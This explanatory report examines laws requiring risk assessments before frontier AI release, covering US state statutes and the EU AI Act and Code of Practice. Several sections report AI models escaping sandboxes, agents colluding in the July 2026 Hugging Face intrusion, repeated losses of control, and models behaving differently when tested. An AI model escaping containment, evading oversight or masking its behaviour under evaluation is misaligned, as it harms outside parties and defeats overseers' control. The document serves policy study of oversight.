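# Legal requirements for risk assessments before deploying powerful AI systems

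## What does it mean for a law to require a risk assessment before an AI system is released?

A law that requires a risk assessment obliges someone, usually the company that built the AI system, to judge and record what harm the system could cause, and how likely and severe that harm would be, before the system is used. Legislatures have long required such assessments from drug makers and the operators of nuclear plants. For the most capable AI models, the duty dates only from 2025, when the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect and California and New York enacted their own laws (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Illinois followed in 2026.

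Laws that "require a risk assessment" differ considerably in what happens after the assessment is done. Some only require the company to publish it, while the strictest keep the system off the market until an official approves its release.

### From training to release

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how such a model is developed in stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad store of information. In post-training, they refine it, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.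 They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. They deploy the resulting system, or make it available for use, only after these steps, and they continue to change it afterwards.

Risk assessments rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find ways to make it cause harm. Companies and governments already base release decisions partly on these tests, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and some then behave differently, so a red team's failure to find problems does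 not show that the risk is low.

The stages overlap and repeat, which complicates drafting a statute. An assessment covers one version of a model, and the developer may resume training that model a week later.

### Internal deployment

Developers are also the first users of their own models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. It gives the example of Anthropic, which used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

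A model is often more dangerous inside the company than in a customer's hands. Kwon and Casper point out that employees may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code or start new training runs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the possible harms in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025): thieves may copy the model, employees may secretly misuse it, and the model may itself pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of these harms. METR still wants such tests, since they can prevent many harms by outside users, but considers them insufficient.

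In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in late May OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had let the evaluation run. OpenAI had not released the model, so no release had triggered a duty to assess its risks. Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether European law covered the model anyway. Constantin thought it might not, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases.

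Internal use also has a slower effect, because developers use their current models to build the next ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of this at Anthropic by a METR team. The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. But if even the lower figures are right, decisions about internal use help determine what reaches the public and how soon. Outsiders such as customers, researchers and competitors notice a released model's faults, but they learn of an internal model's faults only if the company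 reports them or something goes badly wrong.

### Assessing a model and assessing a use

Some laws concern what a model could do, whoever uses it, while others concern how a particular tool will affect particular people, such as job applicants screened by an employer. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covers both. An automated decision system produces a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision. Examples include hiring tools and the tools that produce the risk scores some courts consult in bail decisions.

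Someone who assesses a hiring tool can examine a specific decision about a specific group of people, and can often compare the tool's scores with how applicants later performed. Even crude experiments can reveal a lot, as the committee shows with tools that score applicants' recorded video answers. Researchers raised the scores by adding glasses to the applicant or books to the shelf behind them, and the journalist Hilke Schellmann scored well while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

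Assessing a general-purpose model is harder, because it has no single purpose and no fixed group of users. The assessor has to imagine a user, such as a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and estimate how much the model would help. Often the harm has never occurred, so there are no past outcomes to check the estimate against. In May 2025 the committee called the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, "speculative and remote" for the moment. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had described models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

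The same product may need both kinds of assessment. If a firm builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the model's developer can show that the model gives no useful help to weapon makers, but the tool may still rank women below equally qualified men. Showing that the tool is fair also doesn't establish that the model is safe. Another proposal is to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, rather than models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a paper supporting this approach. The paper draws on American practice in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

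### The four choices

The drafters of a law requiring a risk assessment before an AI system is released must decide what triggers the duty, what the assessment must cover, which instrument it must use, who checks it, and what consequences it has.

A trigger combines an event with a threshold. The event may be public release, internal use or a substantial change to a model. The threshold determines which systems are covered, and in US state laws on frontier models it is more than 10^26 computing operations in training. This threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the number of operations without testing the model. But developers now also improve results by using more computation each time someone uses a model, and Bengio and colleagues observe that this may make thresholds based on training less effective. The events can also be unclear. Kwon and Casper found that the California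 and New York laws explicitly address internal use but do not define key words such as "extensively", or specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports.

Legislators also choose which harms the assessment must cover. They may limit the duty to catastrophic risk, which in US statutes means roughly mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, or they may include discrimination and everyday errors. They can also specify the instrument, a fixed procedure that turns evidence into a statement of risk, or let the developer choose it. The committee quotes the data journalism scholar Meredith Broussard, who counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and thinks it unlikely that one system could satisfy two of them. An employer that can choose the definition therefore has some control over the result. For frontier models, the instrument might be a set of biology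 questions, a red-teaming exercise or a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

A law may require no outside check of the assessment, or it may require one by an auditor or a public body. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. A statute could make such testing compulsory. How much the checker may see matters as much as who the checker is. Kwon and Casper note that under the California and New York laws, the state receives confidential summaries of risk but not the evaluation data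 behind them.

### What follows from the assessment

The possible consequences of an assessment range from mild to severe. The mildest is a duty to publish it. California's SB 53 works largely this way, and *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law contains no requirement "to mitigate that risk in any way". On this reading, a developer could publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day. Publication does at least give customers, investors and courts evidence to use against the company later.

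Under a duty to file, developers must send the assessment to a public authority, often in confidence. SB 53 also includes a limited duty of this kind, since large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Filing ranks above publication because the authority may have powers to act, though the ranking is imperfect because far fewer people read a confidential file. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a further federal requirement for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

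An audit adds a second assessment to the company's own. A 2021 New York City law, for example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools every year.

An even stronger law would forbid release when the assessment shows too much risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists as a shared component a commitment to halt deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the matching protections are ready. A statute that turns this voluntary commitment into an obligation has to state how much risk is too much or let the developer decide, although Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

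The strongest consequence is a duty to wait for permission. An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. This moves decision authority, the legal power to decide whether a product may be released, from the company to the state. A duty to publish or file leaves that authority with the developer, and a duty to refrain limits the developer's choice without giving it to anyone else.

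Some proposals fall between these steps. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer should file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a covered model with an auditor. The developer would then wait, at first 10 days and later perhaps as many as 90, before using that version internally for anything but safety testing. The delay would guarantee time to test the model without requiring anyone to approve it.

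### Why legislators ask for assessments

Instead of requiring a risk assessment, a law could set detailed safety rules, like those that specify how thick a building's walls must be, but nobody yet knows what those rules should be for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably train a model to behave as intended, explain why it produced a given output, or demonstrate the measured reliability that regulators expect in older safety-critical industries. The models also improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

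Policymakers face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may expose society to serious harm. Requiring a risk assessment lets policymakers act early without fixing the details. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as leaving companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. This approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned.

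The assessment bears on the release at hand and supplies evidence for better rules later. A law can do well at producing evidence while hardly affecting the release. But the evidence must reach people who can use it, and commercial secrecy hinders this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but policymakers reading the public version still lack that evidence.

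### The assessor's interest in the result

The company that writes the assessment usually wants to release the product. It may lose customers during extra months of testing, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues treat this mismatch as a market failure. The company also knows far more about the model than anyone who might contradict it. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers together with governments and standards bodies. The paper concludes that voluntary action by developers alone is insufficient.

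An assessor has to choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and where to draw the line between a warning sign and an ordinary result. Even an honest assessor who hopes for release may resolve each doubt in favour of release. Outside review can expose such judgements. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen a private version of the report, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

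Using an outside assessor does not fully remove conflicts of interest. METR worked under terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information, and an auditor who depends on fees from developers has a reason to keep them satisfied. Governments also have interests of their own, since many regard a strong AI industry as a strategic asset.

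## What must developers assess under the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, and the three laws share most of their wording. They require the largest developers to write down how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, to follow what they have written, and to publish a summary of their findings when they release a model. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The legislatures of California and New York had both passed stronger bills earlier.

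### The bans on release

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill would also have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

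Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also wanted rules that were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities and could keep pace with the technology, according to *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the next bill. His objections concerned the bill's coverage and evidence more than the idea of banning dangerous releases, but the ban did not return. Newsom convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed its recommendations. The Assembly committee called SB 53 narrower than its predecessor and described its method as a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

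New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article, including the ban on unreasonably risky deployments, with a text modelled on California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the final version also leaves out the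 third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, and lowers the fines.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that takes 8 x 10^25 operations to pre-train and 3 x 10^25 to post-train therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

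Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The first version of New York's law had no revenue test. It covered models based on computation and a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState.

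A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses of all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a very powerful model would not be fined under them for failing to publish its report.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that contain the thresholds, according to the archived text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature would have to make any changes.

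### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer has to look for, and it is narrower than the phrase suggests. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

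- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Many harms fall outside this list. A thousand separate frauds that together cost $1 billion do not qualify, because the damage must arise from one incident. On a plain reading, a cyberattack that a criminal gang directs step by step with a model's help does not qualify either, because a human is supervising it. The laws also exclude harm from information that people can readily find elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. They leave discrimination and everyday errors to other laws.

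The definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so even a model that never leaves the company can pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics for the framework to cover. The most important for a release are how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, what protections it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews these thresholds and protections when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Other topics include using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft, and responding to incidents.

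The laws list the topics a developer must address but let it decide how to address them. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither law specifies a test that the developer must run or a maximum level of risk. For example, a company could comply with the item on outside assessors by describing a very modest role for them.

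A developer must, however, follow the framework it has written. This is the strongest requirement in the laws because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less. A developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must give facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the long technical document that many companies already issue with a new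 model, can serve as the report. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

In these laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use therefore never triggers a transparency report, but the developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer's confidential quarterly summaries to the state cover the same risks. In California, the developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the state in writing, while in New York the supervising office must agree to the change.

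### Where the three laws differ

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar in what they require developers to assess, and differ mostly in filing, checking and penalties. That similarity supports the view in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws are so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an "emerging patchwork".

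| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
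| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill. The finer details for Illinois come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Senate passed before the bill reached its final form. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same main duties in the signed act.

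According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Under the engrossed text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

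The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and examines its internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. A clean audit would still have some value, since California and New York do not require anyone independent to confirm that a company did what its transparency report describes.

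### One model on release day

Suppose a company had revenue of $2 billion last year and has trained a model with 3 x 10^26 operations. The company is well over both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states.

If the company releases the model in late December 2026, only California's law is in force. The company's website must have a framework that covers the model and a transparency report with the summaries described above. It can publish the report at the same time as the model. It does not have to file anything with the state about the release, but it must still submit the periodic summaries on internal use, which follow a separate schedule.

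New York's law also applies to a release in February 2027. The company can use the same framework and report, but it must also have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the office's costs. The disclosure requirement comes closest to a licence, because a large developer without a statement may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. However, the statement must give only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. It does not have to cover the model's risks, and the act sets no safety test. The penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day.

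Illinois requires a similar statement from the same date. It also appears to require a transparency report from 2027, because the engrossed text sets no later start date for that duty, although the framework becomes compulsory only in 2028. The gap hardly matters for this company, which needs a framework for the other two states anyway. From 1 January 2028 the company must also hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit is not tied to a model's release, so the model could go on sale before the first audit is finished.

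Suppose the company finds in testing that the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen. Whether it may release the model depends on its framework. If the company has promised to withhold such a model until certain protections work, releasing it before they work breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation, or 0.05% of the company's yearly revenue. If it has promised only a review by senior staff, it may hold the review, report the result truthfully and release the model.

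None of the three laws requires an official to approve a release or even read the assessment beforehand. None lets a state body stop a release because the risk is too high. A risky release is banned only if the developer's own written rules ban it.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 changed little about which documents the leading companies publish. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or sufficiently. The law did change the consequences for a company that doesn't follow its framework, and a dispute over this arose within weeks.

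In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could see no sign of these safeguards and alleged that the release broke SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

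OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

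OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test for the disputed condition and judged the result. A court could overrule OpenAI on each of these, but only if the attorney general sues, because nobody else may seek the penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested another part of the law, the duty to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack, in which hundreds of AI agents targeted another company but killed or injured no one, does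 not obviously fit. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

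### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack, in the first big case about a frontier model's behaviour in California. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, general laws that long predate such models, but not SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a claim under it can rest on the breach of another statute.

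Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its experiments were under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

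These are allegations, and OpenAI objects to the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The remedies may explain Bonta's choice of laws. SB 53 provides for fines, while under the older statutes he can ask for court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He can also seek $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If he wins, a judge could control how OpenAI tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53. But the order would come after the harm and would bind only one company.

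### Is publication enough?

Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rates the law as vague on safety because the law does not prohibit deployment, require a particular method for setting safety levels or provide for real-time monitoring. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, likewise told Nolan that the law requires little, since developers need only adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

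AI companies also criticised SB 53 in 2025, but as a first step towards heavier regulation. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for the state's housing shortage. The comparison does not fit SB 53 well, because developers do not have to wait for anyone's approval. It has held up better as a prediction about later bills. OpenAI has since changed its position and, The Next Web reports, now wants California to toughen the law.

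Newsom defended SB 53 at its signing as a way to protect the public without stifling the industry. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describes "commonsense guardrails" that build trust and encourage innovation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues offer a more substantial defence. They argue for gathering evidence before settling the rules, and point out that even a government that wants to control releases will need trustworthy test results and incident reports. But they consider SB 53 insufficient, and write that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor to their work has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another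 contributor now works for the state office that receives the reports.

This defence is persuasive about why a legislature might begin with transparency, but the events of 2026 count against SB 53 even on the defenders' own terms. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, the most informative incident of the year should have reached the state through the law's reporting channel, and it did not. That could be fixed by widening the definition of a reportable incident, which requires deaths, injuries or something close to catastrophe. Wider reporting would not answer Stanford's objection, because even if the state knew about every incident, it would still have no power under SB 53 to hold back a model.

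### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 two California legislators introduced bills that go well beyond SB 53. Neither is law.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those that occurred in the summer, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour when lives are at imminent risk.

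The state would also assign embedded evaluators to large developers. These outside experts would work inside a company with continuing access to its models and records, so they could question an assessment while the company was still writing it. The Office of Emergency Services would gain the power to issue emergency orders, for instance to contain an incident or to disclose information about one. The office's summary describes no requirement that the state approve an ordinary release.

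AB 1 would also cover more models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the bill would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. It would define a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. The imaginary company above would almost certainly remain covered, and the law would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

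SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of development. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, calls it much more aggressive than the other. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer may devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before a developer could use a new model for AI research. The delay resembles the waiting period for internal deployment that annawang proposed. The bill could also lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance, and the government would decide when to change those limits. Under such limits, a developer might not be allowed to proceed even with a favourable risk assessment.

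Bonta's department formally co-sponsors both bills, and some employees of the affected companies have welcomed them. Support for SB 27 is more mixed. The commentator Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's choice of a fraction of a company's computing power as the quantity to cap.

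## What does European Union law require before a powerful model goes on the market?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the developer of a highly capable general-purpose model to test it and to assess and reduce its "systemic risks". As in the three US states, the developer can release the model without anyone's approval. But a regulator, the European Commission, can examine the model and order it off the market. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, promising to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

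### Which models the rules cover

A systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. This definition is broader than that of catastrophic risk in the US state laws. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar loss, and the harm need not come from one incident, so a thousand separate frauds could count.

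Article 51 presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold that California's AB 1 would adopt. The article has no revenue test. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

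Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing long in advance, so the Commission should usually hear of a model before its training ends. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply.

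### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack.

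The article does not set a limit on acceptable risk, explicitly ban the release of a model that fails its assessment, or set a deadline for completing the assessment. The Code of Practice supplies most of these details.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after independent experts it had appointed led nine months of drafting. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework, similar to California's frontier AI framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its first such model. It must then run lighter tests at set points during development and complete a full risk assessment before release.

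The imaginary company from the previous section would begin by identifying risks. Every signatory to the Code must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes collusion between AI systems. The July attack on Hugging Face is an example of such collusion.

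The company then analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as research and records of past incidents, and runs evaluations to find out what the model can do in practice. It uses both to work out how the harm would happen, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity in either numbers or words. The Code also sets standards for the quality of the evaluations.

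Next the company compares the results with its "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that it has defined in advance in its framework. For the four named risks, the company must define the tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, it might define a lower tier as helping a trained biologist work faster, and a higher one as guiding a novice through most of the steps.

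The company must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its protections. Suppose a model reaches the company's higher tier when novices using it complete 50% of the steps in a laboratory exercise, and in the test they complete 42%. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company must treat the model as having reached that tier.

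A signatory of the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first add protections, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. In California, a framework may require only a review by senior staff before a dangerous model is released. A signatory of the Code cannot adopt such a framework, because it must define what makes a risk acceptable and abide by that definition, although it chooses the definition itself.

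### When the Model Report is due

The company must explain in a Safety and Security Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate this conclusion. The report must describe how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also give the test results, describe the protections, and either include any reports from outside evaluators or justify not using outside evaluators.

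The Code requires the company to write the report before releasing the model, but the company can wait until launch day to give the AI Office access. There is no waiting period for the AI Office to read the report, and the Office does not have to reply. The law firm BCLP summarises the rule slightly more strictly, as a duty to give the AI Office the report before placing the model on the market.

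The company may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. If it released the model on Monday 1 March 2027, the interim report would be due at once and the full one by 22 March, when millions of people could already be using the model.

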